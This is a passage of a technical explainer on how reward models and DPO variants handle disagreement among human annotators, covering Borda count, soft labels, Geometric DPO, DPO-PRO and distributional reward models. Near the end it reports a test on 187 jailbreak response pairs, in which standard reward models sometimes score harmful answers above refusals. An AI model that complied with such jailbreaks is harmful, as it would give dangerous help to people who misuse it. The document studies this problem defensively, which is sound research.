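Borda count is therefore an average of percentiles (the formula counts a response's comparison with itself as a tie), and percentiles compress differences at the extremes. If a person's utilities follow a bell curve, improving an average response by one standard deviation raises it from the 50th percentile to the 84th. A second standard deviation adds 14 points, and a third adds only 2. A response that would transform someone's life may rank only slightly above one they like a lot.

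Siththaranjan and colleagues show how much this can matter in a small experiment with responses numbered from 0 to 1. Below 0.8, a response's utility equalled its number for everyone. From 0.8 up, its utility was double its number for half of the people and zero for the other half, so average utility still equalled the number. But the Borda count falls from 0.90 to 0.45 at 0.8, where responses become contested. A contested response with an average utility of 0.8 therefore ranks level with an uncontested one with a utility of 0.35. When the researchers fitted an ordinary reward model to simulated comparisons, its scores closely followed Borda count rather than average utility.

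Giving less weight to strong preferences can also protect people. Suppose 1% of users would each gain 1,000 units of utility from a chatbot that promoted their fringe cause in every answer, and everyone else would each lose 5. Promoting the cause would raise average utility by about 5 units, but 99% of users would vote against it. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

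Borda count also avoids a problem with average utility, which requires comparing one person's units of utility with another's. Percentiles run from 0 to 100 for everyone, so no one gains influence just by having more intense feelings. The drawback is that percentiles treat a student who needs financial aid the same as a fanatic. A developer would need some other reason to give one more weight than the other.

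### How a compromise can win

When there are more than two responses, Borda count can favour one that few people strongly prefer. Shirali and colleagues illustrate this with summaries of three lengths and three groups of readers of equal size. One group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones.

| Utility to | Short | Medium | Long |
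|---|---|---|---|
| Readers who like long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Readers who like short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Readers who like medium summaries | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium-length summary has the lowest average but the highest Borda count, by half a percentage point. Shirali and colleagues assume that each reader's votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. Against a short summary, medium wins 73% of the votes from readers who like long summaries, 73% from those who like medium ones, and 5% from those who like short ones. Its average win rate is 50.3%, and by symmetry it does equally well against a long summary. Short and long tie with each other, so each has a Borda count of 49.8%.

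Such a small lead has little effect on the policy. Medium's fitted score is only 0.013 higher, so even with a KL coefficient of 0.1, the policy would write medium summaries just 1.14 times as often as short ones if the reference policy wrote all three lengths equally often. But a policy trained on average utility would write short and long summaries equally often, each 28 times as often as medium ones. The main harm in this example is that the reward model gives the three lengths nearly equal scores, although medium is clearly worse on average.

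The size of medium's lead depends on how reliably people vote for the option they value more. The table shows the Borda counts for the same readers and utilities with different amounts of random error in the votes.

| How readers vote | Medium | Short or long |
|---|---|---|
| Always for the length they value more | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Bradley-Terry, as in the example | 50.3% | 49.8% |
| Bradley-Terry with every utility gap halved | 47.6% | 51.2% |

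Medium wins easily if readers make no errors, but loses if they make more errors than in the original example. When votes are noisy, people who care a lot vote more consistently than people who barely care, so the vote shares partly reflect how strongly people feel. That information disappears if everyone votes reliably. Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity to noise in another example, where doubling the noise parameter reversed the order of the top two responses.

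Whether a compromise is a bad outcome depends on what developers want. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda count as favouring broadly acceptable responses that no group strongly objects to, and report the standard criticism that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. However, the votes don't record how strongly anyone objects, so a response can win even if a group strongly objects to it. In the college-aid example, the winning response seriously harms a fifth of the students.

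### Why the sampled alternatives matter

A response's Borda count depends on its opponents, so developers can change the ranking by changing which responses they sample for comparison. If they draw both members of each pair independently from the same source, the theorem still holds with a Borda count that gives more weight to responses sampled more often.

Shirali and colleagues show how sensitive the ranking can be to which responses are sampled. Two equally large groups judge responses X, Y and Z. The first group values them at 6, 1 and 4, and the second at 3, 9 and 4, so Y has the highest average, 5, against 4.5 for X and 4 for Z. Y beats X in a direct vote by only 50.2% to 49.8%, but X wins 57% of the votes against Z, while Y wins 52%. If Z, which is neither group's favourite, makes up 2% of the sampled responses and X and Y share the rest equally, the reward model ranks Y first. If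 Z makes up 4%, the model ranks X first, even though neither group's values have changed.

The problem would remain even with unlimited votes. It arises because people disagree. If everybody had the same reward function and voted according to the Bradley-Terry model, the ranking would not depend on how often the developers sampled each response, as long as each one appeared sometimes.

A language model usually writes the responses that annotators compare, so the responses it tends to produce affect the ranking. Halpern and colleagues note that models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer. Each paraphrase gives comparisons against that answer more weight, which helps responses that do well against it and hurts those that do badly. Exact copies are easy to remove, but near-copies are harder to deal with.

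One remedy, which Halpern and colleagues credit to Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others in the sample. Each sampled response is weighted by the share of the space of possible responses that lies closer to it than to any other sampled response. Adding a near-copy then barely changes the scores, provided that people's preferences vary smoothly across the space. The ranking still depends on how developers choose to measure the distance between two responses.

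### How often the ranking changes

Shirali and colleagues analysed 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys of Americans to see whether this matters outside constructed examples. They grouped respondents by political leaning and estimated each group's reward for each answer from how often the group chose it. They then calculated Borda counts with every answer equally likely to be the opponent, and searched for the smallest change in those probabilities that would alter the ranking.

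Changing how answers were sampled could alter the ranking for 306 questions, or 20%, and could change the top answer for 136 of them, or 9% of all questions. For half of the 306, moving 23% or less of the sampling probability between answers was enough to alter the ranking. An arbitrary change would alter fewer rankings, because these figures count every question for which some change would work. For the other 80% of questions, the ranking stayed the same however the researchers varied the sampling.

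One of the sensitive questions asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. With equal sampling, "not too likely" had the highest Borda count, although each political group ranked it only second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward. A moderate change in the sampling probabilities could displace "not too likely" from first place.

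Across the surveys, Borda count and average reward gave the same ranking for most questions. Shirali and colleagues suggest this is partly because the political groups often answered in similar ways. The analysis may understate disagreement because it treats all variation within a group as random error. Survey answers are also an imperfect stand-in for preferences between chatbot responses. Someone who says they are unlikely to buy an electric car is describing their own plans, not choosing an answer for everyone else.

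Shirali and colleagues also tested ordinary training on simulated users. They generated votes on about 160,000 pairs of chatbot responses from three equally common types of user: one preferred long text, one short and one medium-length. A reward model trained on these votes agreed with the average reward on 89.6% of test pairs, so even strong disagreement left most pairwise rankings correct. DPO agreed on only 67.4%. In theory the two methods should produce the same ranking, so much of DPO's extra error probably came from imperfect training, not from the way it combined people's preferences.

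## Training on vote shares instead of majority labels

When a pair has several votes, developers can train on the share of annotators who chose each response instead of keeping one winner. The simplest way is to put the soft label $p$ straight into the Bradley-Terry loss. If the model scores A higher than B by a gap $d$, the loss on the pair, known as cross-entropy, is

$$\ell(p, d) = -\,p \log \sigma(d) - (1-p)\log \sigma(-d)$$

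This equals the average loss over the individual votes. In the bakery example, each of the seven votes for A adds $-\log\sigma(d)$ to the total, and each of the three votes for B adds $-\log\sigma(-d)$. Dividing by ten gives the formula with $p = 0.7$. The two losses are equal for every value of $d$, so they train the same model. Recording each vote as a win or loss therefore preserves the split, which is lost when developers replace the votes with a majority label and $p$ changes from 0.7 to 1.

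Training on each vote separately differs from training on one soft label per pair only in how much each pair counts. A pair with ten votes has ten times the influence of a pair with one when the votes are separate, but the same influence when each pair has a single soft label.

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove a more general result in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*. Suppose annotators can give any answer from 0 (B is better) to 1 (A is better), with 0.5 for a tie. If their average answer equals the share of the population that prefers A, the expected loss is the same whatever scale they use, because the loss is linear in the label. A finer scale can still help when data are limited, because each answer is less noisy. For example, if 80% of people prefer A, votes of 0 or 1 have a variance of 0.16. If annotators call a tie 40% of the time and choose A otherwise, the average is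 still 0.8 but the variance is 0.06.

When a dataset of binary comparisons keeps every annotator's label, it records the share of annotators on each side but not how strongly they feel. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) is therefore only partly right when it argues that binary comparisons flatten people's preferences even in these datasets.

Singh and colleagues compared soft and majority labels using real human votes, but on classification tasks rather than preferences between responses. They separated the soft-label loss into the entropy of the votes, which no model can change, and the KL divergence between the annotators' vote shares and the model's predicted probabilities. Soft labels reduced that divergence by 13% on a sentence-inference dataset, 16% on politeness ratings and 32% on ambiguous images. They give 32% as the average, but these figures average about 20%. Some reduction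 was expected, since soft-label training minimises the divergence directly. Accuracy rose from 51.8% to 55.3% on sentence inference and barely changed on the other two datasets.

### Three ways to use a vote share in DPO

In DPO the scores come from the policy itself. Let $h$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-odds of writing A instead of B:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi(B \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}$$

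The implied score gap is $\beta h$, so the policy's implied preference for A is $\sigma(\beta h)$. When the majority label is A, ordinary DPO minimises $-\log\sigma(\beta h)$.

Conservative DPO minimises $\ell(p, \beta h)$, a weighted average of the DPO loss if A wins and the DPO loss if B wins. It therefore gives the same result as ordinary DPO trained on every vote. The loss is lowest when the implied preference equals $p$.

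The method began as a correction for labelling mistakes. In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) trace it to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell and derive it by assuming that every recorded winner has the same probability $\varepsilon$ of being wrong. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, every pair gets a soft label of 0.9, whether annotators were unanimous or almost evenly split.

Chowdhury and colleagues object that this biases training if each pair has a correct winner, because the policy stops at 0.9 when the error-free label would be 1. Their alternative, robust DPO, subtracts the loss for the reversed label:

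$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(1, \beta h) - \varepsilon\,\ell(0, \beta h)}{1 - 2\varepsilon}$$

Averaged over random label errors, the robust DPO loss equals the loss on error-free labels. If the three votes for B in the bakery example are mistakes, $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and robust DPO treats the pair as a unanimous win for A. But if those three people do prefer B, the correction removes a real minority preference from the data.

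*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) introduces identity preference optimization (IPO), which uses a squared loss so that the KL penalty still constrains the policy when votes are unanimous. Unanimous votes are common in small samples. If 80% of people prefer A, three annotators will all choose A about half the time. IPO maximises the policy's average win rate against sampled alternatives, minus the KL penalty. This average win rate is the Borda count, which ordinary reward models also use implicitly to rank responses.

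For a majority label, IPO minimises $(h - \frac{1}{2\beta})^2$, which has a finite target. Conservative IPO lets the soft label set the target:

$$\left(h - \frac{2p-1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

The target is zero for an even split and rises linearly to $1/(2\beta)$ for a unanimous vote. Averaging the standard IPO loss over the individual votes gives the same loss plus a constant, so this method also requires only binary votes.

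Geometric DPO works differently. In *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels*, Furuta and colleagues replace the winner's probability with a weighted geometric average of both responses' probabilities, $\pi(A)^p\,\pi(B)^{1-p}$, and the loser's with $\pi(A)^{1-p}\,\pi(B)^p$. Dividing one by the other leaves $\pi(A)/\pi(B)$ raised to the power $2p-1$. If we ignore the normalising constants, as they do, the loss becomes

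$$-\log \sigma\big((2p-1)\,\beta h\big)$$

Geometric DPO gives a unanimous pair the ordinary DPO loss, and an evenly split pair has no effect on training. Training on each vote separately cannot reproduce this loss, because the vote share $p$ for a single vote is 0 or 1, which reduces Geometric DPO to ordinary DPO.

The table shows where each loss is lowest for one pair, and what that would mean for the bakery question if the reference policy were equally likely to write A or B.

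| Method | Value of $h$ at the minimum | Ratio of A to B written, with $p = 0.7$ and $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO with majority labels | Infinite | Never writes B |
| Conservative DPO | $\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | About 4,800 to 1 |
| Conservative IPO | $\frac{2p-1}{2\beta}$ | About 7 to 1 |
| Geometric DPO | Infinite if $p > 0.5$ | Never writes B |

Conservative DPO has the same optimum as RLHF with a reward model that fits the votes exactly, so its output distribution is just as lopsided.

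### How hard each method pushes

Each training step raises the log-probability of A and lowers that of B, in proportion to $\beta$ times a weight. The weights are

$$\text{DPO: } 1-\sigma(\beta h) \qquad \text{Conservative DPO: } p-\sigma(\beta h) \qquad \text{Geometric DPO: } (2p-1)\big(1-\sigma((2p-1)\beta h)\big)$$

Suppose the policy's implied preference for A is currently 0.6.

| Soft label $p$ | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
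|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.40 | −0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 0.95 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.37 |

DPO applies an equally strong update to all three pairs. The two soft-label methods make nearly the same update when the vote is lopsided. When A's vote share is 0.55, Geometric DPO still raises A's relative probability slightly, but conservative DPO lowers it because the policy already favours A more than the annotators do.

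Furuta and colleagues consider conservative DPO's corrections near an even split unnecessary, because they see no need for the policy to balance two equally good responses. More precisely, the correction at $p = 0.5$ restores the reference policy's ratio between the two responses' probabilities, which may not be equal.

Geometric DPO's weight stays positive for any $p$ above 0.5, so training never stops widening the score gap between the two responses. With enough training, the policy would favour the choice of a 55% majority as strongly as that of a 95% majority. When the implied score gap is large, contested pairs even get more weight than clear ones. At a gap of 5, the weight is 0.038 for a pair with $p = 0.55$ but only 0.010 for one with $p = 0.95$, because multiplying the gap by $2p-1$ makes the contested pair look less settled than it is. Geometric DPO therefore gives contested pairs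 less influence early in training, but it does not teach the policy what share of people prefer each response.

### What Geometric DPO achieved

Furuta and colleagues first compared the methods on a toy problem with 100 actions and a reward that changes linearly from one action to the next. The training data clustered around the 20th and 70th actions, and simulated votes followed the Bradley-Terry model. Conservative DPO produced a policy whose most likely action had a low reward, while DPO and Geometric DPO put probability on high-reward actions. The researchers consider this a flaw in conservative DPO because a system that always picks its most likely action would choose badly.

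But conservative DPO solved the problem as stated. When votes follow the Bradley-Terry model, its scores should approach the true rewards. The researchers combined those scores with the data distribution using a KL coefficient of 1, which gives the exact optimum of the RLHF objective. The other two losses exaggerate the differences between rewards, much as a smaller KL coefficient would. A developer who wanted more high-reward actions could lower the coefficient instead.

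The main experiments fine-tuned PaLM 2-XS, a small Google language model, on Reddit summaries, on helpful and harmless conversations, and on Plasma Plan, a set of step-by-step plans for everyday goals such as seeing a film. A larger model, PaLM 2-L, supplied the soft labels. For the original conversation and summary pairs, most of these labels indicated either near certainty or near indifference. To get more labels in between, the researchers built new pairs that each compared a dataset's preferred response with one written by PaLM 2-L. They also made two versions of Plasma Plan with more contested pairs. Skewed leaves out pairs with labels of 0.8 and above, and in Stairs, pairs become rarer as the label rises.

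PaLM 2-L then judged the trained models' responses against GPT-4's. The table shows how often each model won.

| Training data | DPO | Conservative DPO | Geometric DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries | 4.0% | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| Helpful conversations | 16.2% | 16.1% | 19.8% |
| Harmless conversations | 41.0% | 39.5% | 43.3% |
| Plasma Plan | 66.2% | 35.7% | 72.4% |
| Plasma Plan, Skewed | 67.6% | 44.6% | 72.4% |
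| Plasma Plan, Stairs | 65.9% | 46.2% | 68.9% |

Geometric DPO beat DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 to 6.2 percentage points. Conservative DPO was close to DPO on the first three datasets and 20 to 31 points behind on the plans. The researchers also trained Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and compared their plans with PaLM 2-L's. Geometric DPO again beat DPO, by 2 to 5 points, and conservative DPO again trailed DPO, by 4 to 8.

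Furuta and colleagues attribute conservative DPO's poor plans to a mismatch between fitting preferences and generating text. They used the trained policies to predict which of two plans PaLM 2-L would prefer. DPO was 94% accurate on pairs like those in its training data but only 62% accurate on pairs that included a plan by GPT-4. Conservative DPO was the most accurate on average but wrote the worst plans. They argue that a well-fitted distribution can peak at a mediocre response, and they generated text greedily, always choosing the most likely next token.

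The researchers did not test this explanation by sampling responses at random. A simpler possible explanation is that they did not tune the KL coefficient for conservative DPO. They searched for the best value on Plasma Plan for DPO (0.1) and Geometric DPO (0.3), but used 0.1 for conservative DPO without a search. Contested labels don't fully explain the result either. If they were the cause, conservative DPO should have done worse on Skewed than on the full Plasma Plan data. It did against PaLM 2-L (69% on Skewed and 76% on the full data), but it did better on Skewed against GPT-4 (45% and 36%). When the researchers trained on helpful and harmless conversations together, conservative DPO beat ordinary DPO on both.

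### What the win rates measure

PaLM 2-L produced the training labels and also evaluated the results. All the methods used its preference labels, but only the soft-label methods also used its confidence in them. Part of Geometric DPO's advantage may therefore come from matching PaLM 2-L's preferences more closely.

Furuta and colleagues used no human vote shares in their experiments and leave those to future work. They compared the judge with a human on 861 pairs of plans and found 81% agreement. This supports using the judge to pick the better plan, but does not show that a label of 0.7 means 70% of people would agree.

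Length may also have helped Geometric DPO, because the judge was instructed to look for complete and informative plans. Furuta and colleagues print two plans from each model. For gathering laundry, Geometric DPO's plan has 7 steps, DPO's has 6 and conservative DPO's has 3. For accepting an online survey, the counts are 11, 8 and 6. Two examples are too few to show whether length affected the results, but a comparison that controlled for length would show this.

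The researchers trained each model once per setting, so their significance tests cover variation between prompts but not between training runs. The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. On Plasma Plan, Geometric DPO won 6 percentage points more often than DPO, but the judge's average probability of preferring its plan was only 1.6 points higher, at 55.9% compared with 54.3%.

The experiments show that a judge's confidence is useful for training, but they do not test whether the models represent disagreement among people. They measure win rates, and a policy that sometimes wrote the minority's preferred answer would score lower, even with a perfect judge.

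Researchers have also trained on human disagreement, but mostly to discount it. *RE-PO* (2025) estimated how reliable each of the 227 annotators in the MultiPref preference dataset was. Llama-3-8B's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of general instructions, rose from 36.7% with ordinary DPO to 41.1% with RE-PO. Estimating reliability makes sense if annotators make mistakes, but an annotator with unusual tastes can also look unreliable.

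*PLC-DPO* (2026) uses an evaluation better suited to disagreement. It scores models on 10,461 MultiPref pairs, grouped into unanimous pairs, divided pairs and pairs that annotators mostly called ties.

### Where soft labels come from

With human votes, developers can calculate the share directly. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) counts a tie as half a vote for each side, so two votes for A, one tie and one vote for B give a soft label of 0.625. The share is coarse when there are few votes, which matters for Geometric DPO. A pair that splits the population evenly should have no influence, but a sample of four votes is often uneven. A 3–1 vote gives a multiplier $2p-1$ of 0.5, and a unanimous vote gives the pair full weight.

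An alternative is to ask annotators for probabilities, as *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests. Most work on soft labels in DPO instead relies on AI judges, because they are cheap. Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, list three ways to get a soft label from one:

- Ask the judge the same question several times and average its choices.
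- Ask it to state a number.
- Read the probabilities it assigns to the tokens for each answer, and rescale them to add up to one.

Furuta and colleagues used the token probabilities and averaged them over both orders of the responses, because judges often favour one position. The Bradley-Terry formula can also convert the gap between a reward model's scores for the two responses into a probability, which serves as a soft label.

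None of these numbers necessarily measures the share of people who prefer a response. Repeated questions measure how consistent the judge is, and token probabilities measure its confidence. A judge could be certain that A is better while people are divided. Zhang and colleagues found that judges picked a winner about as often on pairs people disagreed about as on pairs they agreed about, which suggests that this happens. *Bridging the Gap* (2025) includes a more direct approach for classification tasks, in which a model predicts the label each of several annotators would give. Developers would still need human votes to check those predictions.

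### Graded answers

Many annotators already give more than a binary choice. Liu and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 3 collected four levels of preference, from "marginally better" to "significantly better", then merged the top two levels for training and discarded the rest. Their method keeps every answer and converts it into a soft label between 0 and 1.

Choosing a number for each label is difficult. Liu and colleagues propose telling annotators that "slightly better" means that 75% of the population would prefer the response. This asks people to predict others' opinions, and their theory requires those predictions to be right on average. If annotators instead report how strongly they prefer a response themselves, the average reflects strength of feeling, which plain votes leave out, but it is no longer a vote share. For example, if seven people find A slightly better (0.75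 each) and three find B much better (0 each), the average is about 0.53, although 70% prefer A.

*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tested strength ratings in HelpSteer3, a dataset in which people rate their preferences from slight to strong. It held out one annotator and looked at cases where the others all favoured the same response, checking whether stronger ratings from them made the held-out annotator more likely to agree. The results support using strength ratings as a signal, but they do not show that the steps between ratings are equal or that a rating corresponds to a specific probability.

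Liu and colleagues avoided the question by simulating the annotators. They took the "true" shares from a large reward model and generated answers on scales of two, three and five levels. They then trained two smaller reward models and tested them on RewardBench, a benchmark whose pairs differ from the training data.

| Labels used in training | Llama, 1 billion parameters | Gemma, 2 billion parameters |
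|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels (with ties) | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 81.9% | 87.0% |

Most of the gain came from allowing ties. On pairs like those in the training data, all the labels gave between 93% and 94% accuracy. Because the answers were simulated without bias, the experiment shows what graded answers could add if people used the scale as intended.

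### Allowing for errors in the vote share

All of these methods take the soft label at face value. DPO-PRO, proposed by Kim and colleagues, assumes that it could be wrong by a limited amount and trains against the worst case. The true share can lie anywhere in the range

$$p \pm \sqrt{\rho\, p(1-p)}$$

cut off at 0 and 1, where $\rho$ sets how much error to allow. The worst case is always the end of the range that disagrees most with the policy. If the policy currently favours A, DPO-PRO uses the lower end, and if it favours B, the upper end. It then applies the conservative DPO loss with that value, which adds almost no computation.

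With $n$ votes per pair, setting $\rho = 1/n$ makes the range one standard error on each side of the observed share. For the ten bakery votes, $\rho = 0.1$ gives a range from about 0.56 to 0.84, so training stops at an implied preference of 0.56 instead of 0.7. If the range includes 0.5, the loss is lowest when the policy keeps the reference policy's ratio. With $\rho = 0.1$, this happens for any share between about 0.35 and 0.65. Both DPO-PRO and Geometric DPO reduce the influence of contested pairs, but a narrow majority has no effect in DPO-PRO, while in Geometric DPO it still slowly moves the implied preference towards 1.

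DPO-PRO's range has zero width when the vote is unanimous. A pair with one vote has an observed share of 0 or 1, so DPO-PRO treats it as certain and reduces to ordinary DPO, even though a single vote is very weak evidence. DPO-PRO therefore needs soft labels strictly between 0 and 1.

Kim and colleagues tested DPO-PRO on UltraFeedback, a set of general instructions, using a reward model's predictions as the true shares and mixing in reversed labels. Without added noise, DPO-PRO's win rates across three values of $\rho$ were 40% to 43%, against 44% for ordinary DPO. With 30% of the preference reversed, they were 33% to 35%, against 36%. DPO-PRO beat ordinary DPO only with 60% reversed, at 28% to 29% against 27%, when the labels favour the worse response more often than the better one.

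A second test involved a maternal health charity that can phone 210 of 2,100 mothers each week. The language model had to turn instructions such as "prioritize older individuals" into a formula for choosing whom to call. An AI judge compared each pair of formulas ten times to produce a soft label. Without added noise, DPO-PRO's formulas scored 1% to 6% higher than ordinary DPO's on a human-designed measure, but a judge model gave a higher win rate to only two of the four versions.

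## Giving each response a distribution of scores

A soft label describes a pair of responses, but a standard reward model gives each response a single number. When annotators disagree about a pair, a Bradley-Terry model can only move the two scores closer together. It does this whether annotators barely notice a difference or some strongly like one of the responses and others strongly dislike it. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores with a probability for each. This distribution should show how the value of a response varies with hidden context, such as who is judging it.

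### From score distributions to votes

We predict a vote between A and B by drawing one score at random from A's distribution and, independently, one from B's. A wins if its score is higher, so A's predicted vote share is the probability that this happens. In training, we search for the distributions that make the recorded votes most probable, as in ordinary training with single scores.

The method has two versions. The mean-and-variance version, also known as a Gaussian reward model, assumes that scores follow a bell curve. For each response the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a second number, which a smooth function turns into a positive standard deviation $s$. The difference between two independent bell-curve draws also follows a bell curve, which gives

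$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below $t$. When an annotator picks A, the loss is $-\log P(A \succ B)$. This is Thurstone's model, except that some responses can have a wider spread than others. If every response had the same spread, only the means would matter and the model would behave almost exactly like Bradley-Terry.

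The categorical version fixes a scale of evenly spaced scores $u_1 < \dots < u_n$, and the network outputs a probability for each. Siththaranjan and colleagues used ten scores from 0 to 1. When an annotator picks A, the loss is

$$-\log \sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} P_A(u_i)\,P_B(u_j)\,w_{ij}$$

where $w_{ij}$ is 1 if $u_i$ is higher than $u_j$, ½ if they are equal and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over every combination of scores and adds up the probability of those in which A wins, counting ties as half. This version can represent two camps by putting half of the probability near the bottom of the scale and half near the top. A bell curve always has a single peak in the middle.

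### Equal averages, different spreads

Suppose responses A and B to the bakery question both have a mean score of 1, but A's standard deviation is 2 and B's is 0.5. Two further responses, C and D, have means of 0 and 2 and standard deviations of 0.5. The mean-and-variance model predicts these vote shares:

| Opponent | A's share of the vote | B's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| Each other | 50% | 50% |
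| C (mean 0) | 69% | 92% |
| D (mean 2) | 31% | 8% |

A does worse than B against the weak response and better against the strong one, because some people love A and others dislike it. A Bradley-Terry model trained on these votes would give A and B the same score, since both win half of their votes on average. It would therefore predict the same result for both against C.

The vote between A and B is even whatever their spreads, so only the comparisons with C and D show that A is more divisive. When a dataset has only two responses per prompt, as many do, the network has to infer the spread from votes on similar responses to other prompts.

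The model also makes a strong assumption by drawing the two scores independently. Suppose people differ widely in how much they like direct answers, but everyone agrees that adding a budget to response A would improve it by 0.5. Everyone would then vote for the improved version. With a standard deviation of 2 for both versions, the model predicts that only 57% would, because it treats a person's opinion of one version as unrelated to their opinion of the other. To fit the unanimous vote, training would have to shrink the spreads or push the means apart. The fitted spread can therefore differ from the true variation in how much people value a response. Siththaranjan and colleagues leave open when their method recovers the true distribution.

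### What the spread measures

The spread measures how much people differ, not uncertainty due to a lack of data. Even if unlimited votes let a reward model learn response A's mean exactly, the standard deviation of A's scores would still be 2. But a reward model trained on few legal questions might give a legal answer a narrow distribution centred on the wrong score. Detecting uncertainty due to a lack of data takes other methods, such as training several reward models and checking where their scores diverge.

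The spread also combines lasting differences between people with each person's own inconsistency, because hidden context includes both. A wide distribution indicates that votes on a response are hard to predict from its text, but it doesn't show why.

In the earlier simulation, people disagreed only about responses numbered 0.8 and above. The fitted distributions became much wider at 0.8, so a developer could have seen which responses were contested. An ordinary reward model only gave those responses lower scores.

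To summarise a whole dataset, Siththaranjan and colleagues adapt a statistic from regression:

$$r^2 = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[\mu]}{\mathrm{Var}[\mu] + \mathbb{E}[s^2]}$$

The numerator is the variance of the mean scores across responses. The denominator is that variance plus the average variance within each response's distribution. If hidden context has no effect, $r^2$ is 1, and it falls towards 0 as more of the variation in value comes from hidden context. For the four bakery responses above, $r^2$ is 0.30. If A's standard deviation were 0.5 like the others', $r^2$ would be 0.67.

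### A test on mixed objectives

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Annotators had chosen the more helpful and honest response in half of the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. A reward model trained on both halves isn't given the criterion an annotator used, so the criterion is hidden context.

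At first the models could predict the criterion from the prompt, because the harmlessness annotators had mostly seen prompts written to provoke bad behaviour. The researchers therefore had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite criterion. GPT-3.5's labels were noisy, and matched the original labels 63% of the time when both used the same criterion. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model, as the reward model.

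| Training data | $r^2$, mean-and-variance | $r^2$, categorical |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, $r^2$ was lowest on the combined data, so the method detected the mixture without knowing which criterion applied to which pair. But a developer with a single dataset would not know whether an $r^2$ of 0.53 was low, because the categorical model scored 0.53 on harmlessness data alone and the mean-and-variance model scored the same on the mixture. The categorical model's values may be lower because its training included a small bonus for spreading probability over many scores.

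The researchers also tested whether the distributions could make a chatbot harder to misuse. They collected 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had one safe response and one harmful one. A reward model that scores the harmful response higher would teach a chatbot to comply with the jailbreak.

With a distribution, developers can rank responses by a low quantile instead of the mean. Siththaranjan and colleagues used the 1st percentile, the score that a random draw falls below 1% of the time. For a bell curve this is about $\mu - 2.33s$. In the bakery example it is −0.2 for response B, −1.2 for C and −3.7 for A, so C ranks above A even though it loses to A by 69 to 31.

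| Reward model | Training data | Prefers the harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean-and-variance, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, ranked by mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
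| Categorical, ranked by 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Learning a distribution did not help by itself. When responses were ranked by their mean score, the categorical model preferred the harmful response in 60 of the 187 pairs, compared with 47 for the standard model. Ranking by the 1st percentile cut this to 25 without reducing helpfulness accuracy, so the gain came from ranking cautiously, which the distribution made possible. The mean-and-variance model improved less, to 38 pairs, nine fewer than the standard model, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

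One prompt asked for a Wikipedia article about tools for cutting down a stop sign. The mean-and-variance model gave the harmful article a higher mean score than the refusal because the article was more helpful. But the model also gave the article a wider spread of scores, because it was better on helpfulness and worse on harmlessness, and the article's 1st percentile fell below the refusal's.

If the developers had known which criterion applied to each comparison, they could have trained separate reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness and combined them. The low quantile is useful when nobody recorded that information. Siththaranjan and colleagues scored existing responses but did not test what a chatbot would learn if trained on the cautious scores.

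### The cost of caution

Scoring responses by a low quantile penalises every contested response, whatever people disagree about. In the college-aid example, seeing information about the grant lowers utility by 1 for 80% of students and raises it by 10 for the other 20%. Even if a reward model had somehow learned these exact values, the 1st percentile would be −1 for including the information and 0 for leaving it out. Ranking by that percentile would therefore favour leaving it out, as the majority would.

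A bell curve makes this worse because it is symmetric, so a large benefit to a few people widens it in both directions and counts against the response as if it were a large harm. The values in the example have a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 4.4. A bell curve with that mean and standard deviation has a 1st percentile of about −9, even though no student loses more than 1 unit.

A cautious score therefore suits cases where the worst judgments of a response matter most, as with dangerous instructions. On matters of taste, it favours bland responses. For example, if people differ more about direct advice than about a list of questions, the cautious score will favour the questions even when most people want the advice.

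### Fixing the scale with quality thresholds

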